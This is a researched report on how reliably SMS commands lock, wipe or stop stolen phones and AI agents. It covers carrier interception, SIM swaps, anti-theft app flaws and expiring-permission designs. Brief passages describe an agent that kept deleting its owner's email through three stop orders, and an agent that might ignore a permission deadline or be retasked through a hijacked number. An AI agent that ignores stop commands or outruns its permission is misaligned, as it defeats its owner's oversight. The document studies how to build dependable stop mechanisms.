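SMS has no end-to-end encryption, so messages can be decoded outside the sender's and recipient's devices. The radio link between a phone and the nearest mast is usually encrypted, but that protection ends inside the carrier's network, where machines store and forward the text in readable form, including any password the owner put in it.

### Who can read a text

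A text from a friend's phone mostly passes through carriers, but one sent by a company's software may pass through other businesses too. Companies that text their customers in bulk pay contractors to send the messages, and those contractors often pay subcontractors with cheaper routes. *Two Factor Insecurity*, a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports with Bloomberg Businessweek, explains that any of these intermediaries can see everything it forwards. The journalists obtained almost 100 million data packets that had crossed the network of one intermediary, Fink Telecom Services. The packets contained millions of login codes and other sensitive messages from more than 1,000 companies.

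An owner who sends a lock command from a website may be sending it through an intermediary. Texts to an agent such as Hermes also go through one, Twilio.

Under GSM, the second-generation (2G) standard, a phone has to prove its identity but the network doesn't, so the phone can connect to equipment that imitates its carrier's. Later generations check both sides, but Simon and Anderson noted in 2015 that phones usually fell back to GSM where there was no 3G signal.

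Carriers also have to trust one another. They exchange control messages, known as signalling, to find each other's subscribers and deliver texts to them. On 2G and 3G networks they do this with a set of protocols called SS7, as the British telecoms regulator Ofcom explains. SS7's designers assumed that only trustworthy carriers would have access. As a result, the system doesn't authenticate messages, as the security expert Bruce Schneier notes in *Criminals are Now Exploiting SS7 Flaws to Hack Smartphone Two-Factor Authentication Systems*. An outsider who gains access can pose as a carrier and obtain other people's texts.

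Outsiders have often gained access to the signalling network by leasing Global Titles, the numbers carriers use to identify themselves there. Ofcom (2025) banned the leasing of British Global Titles after the industry's own efforts had failed, and gave the last existing leases until October 2026 to end. The ban doesn't cover Global Titles from other countries, and Lighthouse Reports found Fink Telecom using some from Namibia, Chechnya and Switzerland as well as from Britain.

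*The Tragedy of Convenience* (Danish, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) lists other kinds of exposure: malicious apps that can read texts, large leaks of stored messages and SIM swaps. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (Gegenhuber, 2026) also reports insecure settings in Wi-Fi calling, which connects a phone to its carrier over the internet.

### Bank codes in Germany

In January 2017 criminals used SS7 to intercept the codes that banks texted to German customers, then emptied the customers' accounts. According to Wired, they already had the victims' usernames, passwords and phone numbers and needed only the codes. The Hacker News (2017) reported that the carrier O2-Telefónica had confirmed that an attack from a foreign operator's network redirected texts meant for selected customers.

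The attack redirected the texts, so the criminals could read them and the customers presumably never received them. If the texts had been lock commands, the stolen phones would have stayed unlocked.

Interception continues, although the attackers and their methods have changed. In November 2026 the telecoms security company Enea described a group it calls SilentAir, which had taken over equipment inside Asian mobile networks. Kovacs (2026) reports in *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks* that the group intercepted calls and texts, mainly those of Taiwanese subscribers. The texts included login codes, and the group chose whose messages to take, according to Daws (2026) in *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators*.

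Both cases involved skilled attackers who chose specific targets. A pickpocket is unlikely to have access to a carrier's equipment, so the password on the screen is a greater risk to the owner of an ordinary stolen phone. An organisation that used texts to stop a valuable AI system might have to expect more capable attackers.

### Avast's temporary unlock PIN

Simon and Anderson found that the lock screen of Avast's anti-theft app had an option to send a temporary unlock PIN in a readable text to a contact the owner had named beforehand. The option was presumably meant for owners who had forgotten their usual PIN, but anyone holding the phone, including a thief, could select it.

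The phone sent the PIN unencrypted to the owner's friend, and over GSM it could not verify that it was connected to a real carrier. A thief with the right equipment could therefore intercept the PIN, unlock the phone and remove the app.

Making the PIN temporary helped little because the thief needed it only once. The thief would get in even if the friend was trustworthy.

After Simon and Anderson reported their findings, developers fixed how their apps checked the identity of internet servers. The researchers heard nothing back about the PINs and commands that travelled unprotected over carriers' networks. This may be because the developers couldn't change how carriers handle texts, but Avast could have removed the option.

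### When reading a command does harm

Someone on the route can read a command, delay it or stop it from arriving. Reading does the most harm when the command contains a reusable secret, such as the passphrase in `rpp lock harbour41`.

Danish and colleagues found that a secret in a text can remain useful long after the text arrives. They collected 33 million texts from public websites that display messages sent to disposable phone numbers, and extracted the web links. Some services treat such a link as a password, so anyone who has it can see the customer's details. They opened the links at least a year after the texts arrived, and 177 services still exposed personal information. Some links also let a visitor change a customer's records or get into the account.

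A command with a message authentication code and a counter tells the reader what the owner wants, but contains no secret to reuse.

A one-time code stops working once the phone has accepted it, but someone who intercepts the text and keeps it from reaching the phone has an unused code. If the code works with any command, the interceptor can choose which command to send with it. A message authentication tag prevents this because it is valid only for the command it was computed from.

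Replies can do harm even when they contain no secret. A phone that answers a "locate" command by text sends its position in readable form. Authenticating the command does not hide the reply.

### Why authentication can't prevent delay

A delayed lock command still has a correct tag, but the thief can use the phone until the command arrives, which may be after the deadline. If the command is suppressed, the phone receives nothing to check.

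| Evidence in the command | If someone reads it | If it arrives late | If it never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable password | The reader can send commands | The phone acts late | Missed stop |
| One-time code valid for any command | The reader can use the code if the phone hasn't yet accepted it | The phone acts late | Missed stop |
| Tag with a counter and a deadline | The reader learns what the owner wants | The phone acts late, or not at all after the deadline | Missed stop |

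The harm from a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. If a phone is lying under a café table, a lock command can take an hour without doing any harm. Yue sent her three orders to OpenClaw within three minutes, while it was deleting her email. A hypothetical agent that deletes 50 messages a minute would delete another 500 if a stop command took ten minutes.

An attacker can sometimes block texts without access to a carrier. *Android SMS of Death Flaw Threatens Calls and Phones* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a flaw that lets invisible texts crash a phone's telephony services. The main concern was emergency calls, but a phone in that state would presumably miss a lock command too.

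In *Getting a stranger's phone kicked off the cellular network*, Zorz (2026) reports that researchers found six flaws in how carriers handle reports of lost phones, a system meant to protect owners. For about $4, an attacker could get a stranger's phone or home alarm blocked from the network. The alarm is more like a device that waits for stop commands, because its owner may not notice the lost connection until she needs the alarm.

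A genuine report can cause the same problem. Once the carrier blocks a phone, it can't receive texts over the mobile network, so an owner should send her lock command and allow time for it to arrive before she asks for a block.

### How often texts fail to arrive

Texts also get lost without anyone interfering. In *Analysis of the Reliability of a Nationwide Short Message Service* (2007), Meng, Zerfos and colleagues studied three weeks of records from a nationwide mobile network. Even in normal conditions, the network failed to deliver as many as 5.1% of messages, although it retried failed deliveries. They also examined New Year's Eve 2005, when a surge of messages strained the service.

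These figures come from one network about twenty years ago, and carriers have since replaced much of their equipment. They also cover ordinary texts, whose recipients mostly had their phones with them. A stolen phone is more likely to be switched off or shielded from the network.

Sending a command twice has limited benefit because failures often have a shared cause. If the phone has no signal or the network is overloaded, the second text will probably fail too. If 5.1% of texts fail, both copies would fail about once in 380 attempts if failures were independent, but shared causes make this more frequent. Repeating a command at least does no harm if the phone keeps a counter.

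Recent figures are scarce, partly because mobile networks are hard for outsiders to study. Gegenhuber ranks them among the parts of the internet that are hardest to measure independently. Carriers rarely publish their records. Researchers can run tests on volunteers' phones, but they can't control where the volunteers go or which generation of network their phones use. Gegenhuber and colleagues built a system that lets a modem in one country use a SIM in another, so researchers can test many carriers without shipping SIMs around the world. They have used it to study roaming charges, among other things, and it might also suit a study of text delivery.

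An organisation that wanted to rely on texts could test its own route by sending harmless commands and counting how many arrived. If 300 test commands in a row arrive, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% fail, assuming that failures are independent and the failure rate is constant. At one test a day, that takes about ten months. Even then, the organisation would learn little about how the route performs during a disaster or an attack.

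### What NIST and CISA advise

American agencies now discourage sending login codes by text. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of guidelines completed in July 2025, classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", the only method with that status. An organisation may still use them, but it must accept the risk and acknowledge that it will probably grow. It must also offer users an unrestricted alternative, warn them about the dangers and plan for a time when NIST no longer accepts the method.

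NIST normally requires encryption when a service sends a login code over a separate channel, but it exempts codes sent over the phone network. Its restrictions on SMS codes partly make up for the lack of encryption.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises Americans on digital security, gives stricter advice. Its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) tells people whom spies are especially likely to target, such as senior officials, not to use texts as a second login factor. CISA published it after the discovery that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into telecoms companies. Its reasons are that an intruder in a carrier's network can read the messages and that a fake website can trick people into handing over their codes.

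CISA repeated the advice in November 2025, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. In 2026 a joint notice by the FBI and CISA still referred readers to the guidance.

NIST and CISA are both writing about login codes, which travel in the opposite direction from a stop command. A service sends the code to a person, who then types it into a website. Someone who reads the code on the way can use it first, so one-time codes don't make SMS safe for logging in. An owner's stop command goes straight to the device that has to check it. CISA's warning about readable messages therefore applies to commands that contain a password, but much less to commands with a tag.

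The warning about fake websites mostly doesn't apply to stopping an agent by text, because the owner texts a number she already knows. It would apply if the stop channel asked her to type her secret into a web page.

NIST tells organisations to look for signs that a number has moved to another SIM before they text a code to it. The same concern applies to a stop command, whatever it contains, because a command that goes to the wrong SIM won't stop the agent, even if nobody there can misuse it.

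NIST also points out that some people can't receive texts because they live in areas with poor coverage, and it requires services to offer them another method. A second method matters more for stop commands. Someone waiting for a login code notices when it doesn't arrive and can ask for another, but the owner of a stolen phone can't see whether it has locked.

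## SIM swapping and replaced SIM cards

A carrier keeps a record of which SIM each phone number belongs to. In a SIM swap, a criminal poses as a customer and persuades the carrier to reassign the customer's number to a SIM he holds. He doesn't need to touch the customer's phone. The original SIM is still in it but no longer has a number, so the phone loses mobile service.

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) explains that a phone number normally belongs to only one SIM at a time. A swap rarely takes more than two hours and is often instantaneous. Criminals can also have a number moved to a different carrier (a port-out), which can take several days.

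Carriers make the same changes for honest customers who have lost a phone or bought a new one, so they can't refuse every request. They have to tell the customer from an impostor, which is hardest when her phone is missing, because a code texted to her number would go to whoever has the phone. Lee and colleagues suggest sending the code to an email address or backup number that she registered earlier.

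### The sender's number and the receiver's number

A stop command sent by text involves two phone numbers, and the harm a criminal does depends on which one they take over.

Some devices accept commands from trusted numbers, as phones running FMD or Dr.Web do with numbers the owner has registered. A criminal who takes over one of these numbers can send commands that the device will accept. This gives him more power than forging the number would, because he also receives the replies, including the phone's location if he requests it. A single swap can therefore cause a false stop. It can also cause a missed one, because the number's real owner can no longer send commands from it.

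AI agents such as OpenClaw that take orders from approved phone numbers have the same weakness. A criminal who took over an approved number could presumably give the agent new tasks as well as stop it.

If a criminal takes over the phone number of the device the owner wants to stop, her command goes to his phone instead. A delivery report could mislead her, because it would come from his phone.

An ordinary phone thief has little reason to attempt a SIM swap, because he can take the card out of the phone. The risk is greater for a device that the attacker can't physically reach, such as a computer running an agent that he doesn't want stopped.

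### When the owner replaces her own SIM

The owner of a stolen phone usually wants her number back quickly, because she needs it for calls and the thief may be receiving her login codes. She asks the carrier for a new SIM, and the carrier changes its record exactly as it would in a SIM swap. Texts to her number then go to her new phone, so she can no longer lock the stolen one by texting that number.

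She should therefore send the lock command before she replaces the SIM. If the stolen phone is switched on and has a signal, she may need to wait only a few minutes. If it is switched off, she has to choose between leaving her number on the stolen SIM and giving up the chance to lock the phone by text. For most people, protecting the number probably matters more, since a thief who receives login codes may be able to get into a bank account.

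A command still waiting at the service centre would probably arrive on the owner's new phone. If she has already installed the same anti-theft app there with the same password, the command could lock or wipe the new phone.

### Alerts about a changed SIM

Some anti-theft apps could report that a thief had changed the SIM card. When this happened, Comodo's app automatically sent a text from the new card to a friend's phone, so the friend could see the new number. Comodo advised the owner to send the wipe command to that number.

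This clever use of the thief's own SIM worked only if the new card had service and the friend noticed the alert and passed it on. A thief who used the phone only on Wi-Fi, with no card in it, would not have triggered a useful text. Another thief might have moved his card to a different phone before the owner's command arrived. Without the app, that phone would have displayed the command, including the owner's password, as an ordinary message.

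Such an app also can't detect a SIM swap, because the criminal changes the carrier's record and doesn't touch the card in the phone. Even if the app noticed that the phone had lost service, it couldn't report the loss by text.

| What happened | Card in the stolen phone | Who gets a text to the owner's number | Can the app see a new card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief put in another card | The thief's | Nobody, until someone puts the owner's card in a phone | Yes |
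| The owner replaced her SIM | Her old card, without service | The owner, on her new phone | No |
| A criminal carried out a SIM swap | Her card, without service | The criminal | No |

A thief can't pull out an embedded SIM, but the carrier can still move the phone's number to another SIM.

### The Princeton study

Lee and three colleagues at Princeton University tested how well five American carriers (AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon, Tracfone and US Mobile) checked the identity of people asking for a new SIM. The researchers opened ten prepaid accounts with each carrier and used every account for at least a week to build a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned the carriers and asked them to move each number to a new SIM.

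The assistants played a weak attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number, plus whatever he could find out or influence without getting past a security check. When they couldn't answer a question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten. After each successful request, the researchers made test calls to confirm that the service had moved.

The carriers moved the number in 39 of the 50 cases. All 30 requests to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon succeeded, as did six of the ten to Tracfone and three of the ten to US Mobile.

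The three large carriers had better checks available, including PINs, but a caller who failed several checks still needed to pass only one. The strongest check was therefore almost irrelevant, because an attacker could pass the weakest one instead. Some of the weak checks also relied on account activity that an outsider could influence.

In all nine successful attempts at Tracfone and US Mobile, the employee changed the SIM without authenticating the caller. Lee and colleagues concluded that the carriers' computer systems did not require authentication before a SIM change, so a customer's protection depended on whether the employee followed the procedure.

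The researchers considered their results a lower bound on what real attackers could achieve, since those attackers might know more about the victim or sound more convincing. That seems right for the prepaid accounts they tested, but it is less clear how far the results apply to other customers. The researchers chose prepaid accounts, which made up 21% of American mobile connections at the time (about 77 million), because they could open many without a credit check. They later tried one contract account at each of the three large carriers and found tentative signs of stricter checks, but three accounts are too few to establish much.

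Customers could do little to protect themselves. In September 2019 the researchers opened another prepaid account with each of the five carriers and asked for extra protection against SIM swaps, but none offered any.

These results are more than seven years old, and carriers have changed some of their procedures. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had dropped one of the checks they had criticised.

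### The FCC's rules

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, began work on rules against SIM swapping in September 2021. Its acting chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, said the Princeton study had found that four out of five attempted SIM swaps in the United States succeeded. This overstated the result, because the study consisted of 50 test calls, split equally among five carriers of very different sizes, and did not measure how often real criminals succeed.

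The FCC adopted the rules in November 2023 and, according to Lee and colleagues, cited their research more than 50 times. The rules require carriers to check a customer's identity securely and to notify her immediately of any request to move her number (FCC, 2023). HWG's *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port Out Requests* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that carriers must have a process for failed identity checks and must offer customers a lock on their accounts. The rules cover both prepaid and contract accounts, and they also apply to companies that resell another carrier's service.

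Several of these requirements match faults the study found. A process for handling failed checks could stop a caller from trying one question after another, and the lock gives customers a protection that none of the five carriers offered in 2019. According to LexBlog, carriers must also train employees to recognise this kind of fraud and give victims documentation of it.

The carrier's notice may not help someone whose phone has just been stolen. If the carrier texts it to her number, the thief sees it first. The notice would be more useful to the owner of an AI agent, who could watch for notices about the agent's number if the carrier sent them to an address she checked.

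The rules have been slow to take effect. In July 2024 the FCC partly granted a request from three industry associations for more time. TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) explains that carriers would not have to comply with any of the rules until the federal Office of Management and Budget had reviewed them and the FCC had announced a date. The budget office approved them on 15 January 2025, but according to Nelson Mullins' *CPNI Privacy Cyber Security and TCPA Update*, they would take effect only after the FCC published a notice of that approval. It is unclear whether the FCC has published the notice, and so whether American carriers have to comply yet.

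### What the FBI's figures leave out

According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the FBI received 971 complaints from the public about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17,366,758, or an average of nearly $18,000 per complaint. SIM swaps made up about one in a thousand of all the internet crime complaints it received that year.

Reported losses from SIM swapping have fallen much faster than complaints. In 2023 the FBI received 1,075 complaints, with losses of $48.8 million. By 2025 complaints had fallen by about 10% and losses by 64%. A few very large thefts can change the total considerably, so the fall in losses may be a poor measure of how often criminals take over phone numbers.

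There are almost certainly more SIM swaps than complaints about them. The FBI's figures include only crimes that victims report, and an unknown number of victims never come forward, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). The FBI also assigns only one crime type to each complaint, so a SIM swap used to steal someone's identity may be counted as identity theft. Some people file more than one complaint, which inflates the count, but probably not enough to offset the victims who file none.

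The figures are even less informative about stop commands, because a victim who loses money has a reason to complain to the FBI, while an owner whose lock command went to the wrong SIM may never find out why her phone didn't lock.

### Defences for each number

A carrier lock blocks requests to move a number until the customer removes the lock. Each lock protects one number, either the sender's or the receiver's, so an owner who has registered three friends' numbers as trusted would have to persuade all three to set one up. The carrier's computers also need to enforce the lock, because it adds little protection if employees can override it as easily as employees skipped the identity checks in the Princeton study.

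T-Mobile says its locks and identity checks have helped cut successful SIM swaps against its customers by more than 99% since 2022 (EconoTimes, *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*). SIM-swap complaints to the FBI fell by only about 10% between 2023 and 2025. Both figures can be true, because the FBI's covers every carrier and T-Mobile may have made much of its improvement before 2023. But customers of other carriers do not all seem to have benefited as much.

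A lock can also delay the owner after a theft, because she has to remove it before she can move her number to a new SIM. If she can do that only through an app on the stolen phone, she may have to wait while the carrier confirms who she is.

Another defence is to keep the number private. Even the weak attacker in the Princeton study knew the victim's phone number, because he had to tell the carrier which number to move. Secrecy can't protect a stolen phone, since everyone the owner has called knows its number. It suits an agent better, because the agent could have a separate number that the owner uses only for stop commands. But the carrier and any company that forwards the texts can see that number, and the defence fails once it leaks.

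A secret key independent of the phone number protects against a criminal who takes over the sender's number. If the device checks a message authentication code made with that key instead of checking the sender's number, the criminal gains nothing from the takeover, and the owner can send her command from any other phone as long as she has the key. The key doesn't help if the device's own SIM has been replaced or its number has been moved to another SIM, because the command then goes to a SIM that isn't in the device.

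| Defence | If a criminal targets the sender's number | If a criminal targets the receiver's number |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier lock | Helps, if every trusted number has one | Helps |
| Private number | Helps, if nobody else knows the trusted number | Helps an agent with its own number, but not a stolen phone |
| Key independent of the number | Prevents false commands and lets the owner use another phone | Doesn't get the command to the device |

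The owner also has to be able to replace a lost key without relying on the phone number. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that used texts or calls to check who was logging in. At 17 of them, some settings let a criminal who controlled a customer's phone number take over her account without knowing the password, because the site would also reset the password by text. The researchers reported the problem to all 17 companies, and nine did not fix it. Ten sites recommended a more secure method but suggested a weaker one, such as a text message, as a backup. A stop system that replaced a lost key by texting a new one to the owner would have the same fault.

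None of these defences helps when the thief takes the card out of the phone. A carrier lock keeps the owner's number on her SIM, but the SIM is no longer in the device she wants to lock. She then needs a way to lock the phone that doesn't use her number, such as a command sent over the internet or an automatic lock when the phone loses its connection.

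## Whether the command is carried out and confirmed

A lock command can reach the right phone with the right password and still do nothing, because the app that receives it may not be able to lock the phone. The Cambridge study of ten antivirus apps found several faults of this kind. Owners would rarely have known, since most of the companies' websites displayed a success message whether or not the phone had locked.

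### Apps without administrator rights

Android lets the owner give a security app administrator rights, which allow the app to use the phone's built-in lock screen and factory reset. Nobody can uninstall the app without first removing these rights. The owner has to grant them in Android's settings after installing the app, and the app still runs if she skips that step.

Simon and Anderson found that no app could lock or wipe a phone reliably without these rights. To lock it, an app had to display its own screen, which a thief could get past. To wipe it, an app had to delete records and files in ways that left data recoverable. None of the apps removed the phone's main account or the saved Wi-Fi passwords.

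Only four apps warned the owner that the rights were missing. Avira's warning disappeared for good once she tapped it, even if she granted nothing. Norton, Avast and Trend Micro displayed "Anti-Theft is on", "You are protected" and "Device now protected" to owners who had not granted the rights. The researchers didn't count how many people had skipped the step, but thought many probably had.

### Apps that had the rights and still failed

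Four products (Dr.Web, McAfee, TrustGo and Trend Micro) asked for permission to use the built-in lock but didn't use it. One company argued that using it might break Google's rule against changing a phone without the user's knowledge and consent. Simon and Anderson disagreed, because an owner who sends a lock command is consenting to the lock. Developers also couldn't add anything to the built-in lock screen, such as an address for whoever found the phone, so many apps displayed their own screens.

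Seven apps did not prevent a thief from removing their administrator rights. If the thief did this before the owner sent a command, the app could not carry it out.

McAfee's app tried to prevent this by locking the screen when someone removed its rights. Android's documentation said the system would notify the app before the rights disappeared, but in version 2.3 the notice came afterwards, when the app could no longer use the built-in lock. Another notice came in time on every version the researchers tested, but no app used it.

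Kaspersky's app avoided the problem by turning on the built-in lock when the owner first ran it. The phone was already locked when a thief picked it up, so no command was needed.

All ten apps could use the factory reset to erase other apps' private data, but half didn't set it to also erase the storage that holds photos and videos. Android's documentation may have misled the developers, since it said to leave the relevant setting at zero.

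Lookout and Avast each tried to make up for unreliable erasure by overwriting data. Lookout overwrote every file before deleting it, which works only if the phone writes the new data exactly where the old data was. In a test with 1,000 files, the phone wrote the new data somewhere else for more than 90% of them, so the originals were recoverable. Avast's "thorough wipe" wrote a one-megabyte file 1,000 times, which works only if the phone uses a new place each time. On one phone, more than 99% of the writes went to the same place, so the app mostly erased the same megabyte.

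Neither company could simply overwrite the whole storage area, because Android doesn't let ordinary apps do that. The restriction protects owners from malicious apps, but it also limits apps meant to protect them. A program meant to stop an AI agent could be limited in the same way if it had no more control over the computer than the agent did.

### Why a report of success can't prove a wipe

Most of the web consoles claimed success even when the app had no administrator rights. Three displayed it as soon as the phone acknowledged a wipe command, before any erasing had begun. Better software could have corrected both faults, but not the timing problem that Simon and Anderson describe:

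1. The app receives the wipe command.
2. The app reports success to the company's server.
3. The app starts the factory reset, which erases everything, including the app.

If the phone loses power after the app reports success but before the reset, the thief still has the owner's data. The app can't reset the phone first, because the reset removes the app, which then can't send the report. Lookout's app lengthened the gap by waiting ten seconds before it started the reset.

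A lock is easier to confirm than a wipe because the software is still there afterwards. Apple's *Managed Lost Mode and remote wipe* describes a lock for phones that belong to organisations. Once the lock is on, an administrator can request the phone's location, and a response is at least evidence that the phone is still under the organisation's control.

The timing problem remains when the phone's maker builds the wipe. Apple's devices send an acknowledgement before erasing themselves. Apple's *Erase Device*, written for developers of management software, says that a device doesn't resend its response if the first attempt fails. A missing response is therefore ambiguous too, since the device may have erased itself after its only response was lost. JumpCloud's *Understand the Erase Device MDM Command*, a help page from a company that sells such software, warns customers that a result in its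 log confirms only that the device received the command.

The owner can't confirm the erasure by looking at a map either. Google's service for finding lost phones stops showing a device's location once the device is erased, according to *Find, secure, or erase a lost Android device*. But a phone with a flat battery also stops sending new locations.

A phone can confirm that it was wiped only if some software survives the wipe to send the report. The phone's maker could have the newly reset system report back when it first connects, but a thief may never let it connect. Similarly, an AI agent can't confirm its own shutdown because it is no longer running afterward, but the computer it runs on can check whether its processes have ended.

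### What only the phone's maker can fix

Simon and Anderson concluded that only vendors, the companies that supply the phones and their system software, could make these functions reliable, because only they have full access to the system and the hardware. Apple, for example, offers an instant wipe on certain Macs. The Mac discards the key to its encrypted storage, which makes the data unreadable at once, wherever it is stored, and leaves a thief little time to interrupt.

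Phone makers' own software can fail too. In a separate study, the same two researchers found that built-in resets left data recoverable on some phones running Android 2.2 to 4.4. Manufacturers' changes to Android also made it possible to bypass every app's lock on some phones.

Android's own theft protection has since followed much of their advice. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced that Remote Lock and other protections would be on by default on all new Android 17 devices and on those that owners reset or upgrade, so these owners would no longer have to find the right setting. In six countries, including Britain and Mexico, Google is extending this to phones with Android 10 or later.

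The protections are also harder to turn off. Google requires a PIN, password or biometric check, such as a fingerprint, to turn off the service that finds lost phones. If the owner enables an option called Identity Check, turning off any theft protection away from her usual places requires biometrics. In Android 17, marking a phone as lost adds a biometric requirement to the lock, so a thief who watched the owner type her PIN can't use it to unlock the phone.

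Identity Check works only on phones with a sufficiently strong biometric sensor. Google still warns that erasing a phone may not erase its SD card, a weakness the Cambridge researchers found in all ten apps. These descriptions of the features come from Google, and the antivirus companies had also told their customers that they were protected.

### Phones that no command can reach

A phone can't act on a command while it is switched off or in a Faraday bag, a pouch that blocks radio signals. Google's tools for remotely securing or erasing a phone need it to have power and a data connection. A command may wait for the phone to reconnect, but a delayed wipe can erase a phone that its owner has already found, and JumpCloud warns that nobody can cancel an erase command once it has been sent to a device.

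Google is trying to make phones harder to disconnect. Rakt (2026), in *Android : les smartphones volés seront plus faciles à localiser*, describes a test version of Android with an option that stops a thief from turning off Wi-Fi or mobile data, or switching on airplane mode, while the phone is locked. As of October, Google had not said when ordinary users would get the option. Android Authority found code in an earlier test version that would have blocked nearly every lock-screen shortcut except the flashlight, so Google seems to have chosen a restriction that inconveniences users less. The option doesn't help if the thief puts the phone in a signal-blocking bag or the battery runs out.

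The alternative is a lock that needs no command. Offline Device Lock responds to a lost internet connection, and Theft Detection Lock uses the motion sensors to detect when someone snatches the phone and runs, cycles or drives away. Both can in principle work inside a radio shield, because the phone triggers the lock itself.

These automatic locks will sometimes trigger by mistake. Google admits that ordinary activities can resemble a theft. It limits Offline Device Lock to two locks in 24 hours, presumably to spare people who often lose their signal. A mistaken lock delays the owner by a few seconds, because she can enter her PIN without connecting to a server.

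An automatic wipe should require stronger evidence of theft than a lost connection, because otherwise someone could lose her photographs during a long flight. Apple lets owners set an iPhone to erase itself after repeated wrong passcodes, which works even without a signal.

### Permission that expires

A device can be set to stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, rather than wait for an order to stop. A thief who blocks messages can then keep it running only until the current permission lapses.

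Computer scientists have for decades used permissions that expire to deal with machines that crash or lose contact. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. Until a computer's lease on a file expires, the server won't let anyone change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out.

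The holder has to treat its lease as slightly shorter than the server does, because the message takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree:

usable time = lease length − delivery time − clock uncertainty

If a ten-minute permission takes two seconds to arrive and the clocks may differ by three seconds, the holder should stop after 9 minutes and 55 seconds. These figures are invented, but they show that the correction is small when permission lasts for minutes.

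*Keypad*, a 2011 paper by Geambasu and four colleagues at the University of Washington, applies a similar idea to stolen laptops and USB sticks. Each protected file has its own encryption key, which is kept on a server. The laptop fetches the key when someone opens the file, keeps it for up to about 100 seconds and renews it if the file is still in use. When the owner reports a theft, the server refuses to supply any more keys. The laptop doesn't have to receive a command, so this works even if the thief never connects it to the internet.

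The thief may still get at files whose keys were in the laptop's memory when he took it. Making keys expire sooner exposes fewer files but slows the laptop, because it has to contact the server more often. In one test over a simulated 3G connection, compiling a large program took 79 minutes when keys expired after one second and about 9 minutes when they lasted 100 seconds.

Simon and Anderson considered designs of this kind, including Keypad, as an answer to Faraday bags. They rejected these designs because signing in to a phone would be slow wherever coverage was poor, and owners would be locked out if the server failed or was attacked. Geambasu and colleagues had accepted that they couldn't guarantee access without a network, but they expected this problem to be rare. They suggested that a laptop could borrow keys from its owner's phone over Bluetooth.

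The objection about coverage seems right for phones, which people need most when they are lost or in trouble. It is weaker for an AI agent that can't work without the internet anyway. The objection about server failure applies to both.

Unlike a file system, an agent might also ignore the deadline. Gray and Cheriton designed leases for computers that may crash but otherwise follow the rules. Keypad doesn't rely on the thief's cooperation, because he can't read a file without its key. An agent's permission would similarly have to be something it can't work without and can't renew for itself, such as a temporary login that another service checks. If the agent's own program checks the login, a fault in that program could let the agent keep running.

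### What a ten-minute permission costs

Suppose an agent's permission lasts 10 minutes and the agent renews it every 2 minutes, retrying every few seconds if a renewal fails. These numbers are invented.

The agent renews its ten-minute permission at 14:02. At 14:03 the owner sends a stop command, which gets lost, and tells the renewal service to refuse further requests. The agent can continue until its permission runs out at 14:12, nine minutes after the command. If the owner had acted just after a renewal, the agent could have continued for ten minutes, the maximum. An agent that stopped as soon as the service refused a renewal would run for only a couple of minutes after the command, but the ten-minute limit holds even if the refusal never arrives.

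If the owner sends only the stop command and the service keeps renewing, the agent can run indefinitely. The ten-minute limit starts only when the service begins refusing to renew, so an owner who first waits five minutes to see whether her command worked may have to wait 15 minutes in total.

This arrangement also avoids the timing problem. The renewal service is still running after the agent stops, so it can confirm that it refused the renewal. Ten minutes later, the owner knows without a report from the agent that the permission has expired.

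Now suppose nobody wants to stop any agents, but the renewal service fails at 14:00 and comes back at 14:15. Every agent last renewed its permission between 13:58 and 14:00, so they all stop between 14:08 and 14:10, although nothing is wrong with them. If they restart by themselves when the service returns, each loses five to seven minutes. If someone has to restart them by hand, they lose more time.

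A longer permission protects healthy agents from such failures but lets an unwanted one run for longer:

| Permission lasts | Longest run after a lost stop command, if renewal is refused | Longest service failure that stops no agent | Time each agent loses in a 15-minute failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 to 12 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 to 7 minutes |
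| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 18 minutes | None |

Renewing more often helps a little. If the agents renewed every 30 seconds instead of every 2 minutes, a ten-minute permission would outlast a failure of nine and a half minutes instead of eight, but the agents would send four times as many requests. The permission would still expire during a 15-minute failure.

A second renewal service could keep the agents running when the first failed. But if either service could renew the permission, the owner would have to block renewal at both to be sure an agent would stop.

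## When the wrong person locks or wipes

An attacker who has stolen the owner's password can send a command that passes every check, because the device can't tell him from the owner. In two recent cases, attackers used genuine wipe functions against the people those functions exist to protect. Both attacks used stolen online accounts rather than SMS, so they aren't evidence about the safety of text messages, but they show how much harm a false stop can do when it wipes the device.

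### The KONNI wipes in South Korea

KONNI is a hacking campaign that researchers link to North Korea. Genians, a South Korean security company, examined several victims' computers. Its report, *State-Sponsored Remote Wipe Tactics Targeting Android Devices* (2025), says the attackers got in by sending emails that appeared to come from South Korea's tax service, with a malicious file attached. One victim opened the file, then received a second message calling the first a mistake, and thought no more about it.

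The attackers spent a long time inside the victims' computers and collected passwords. A Google password gave them access to Find Hub, the service for lost Android devices. They located a victim's devices, and as soon as they confirmed that the victim was out, they wiped a phone and a tablet.

After the wipe finished, the attackers sent the same command again more than three times. The devices had no data left to erase, but according to Genians the repeated commands kept the victim from using them again.

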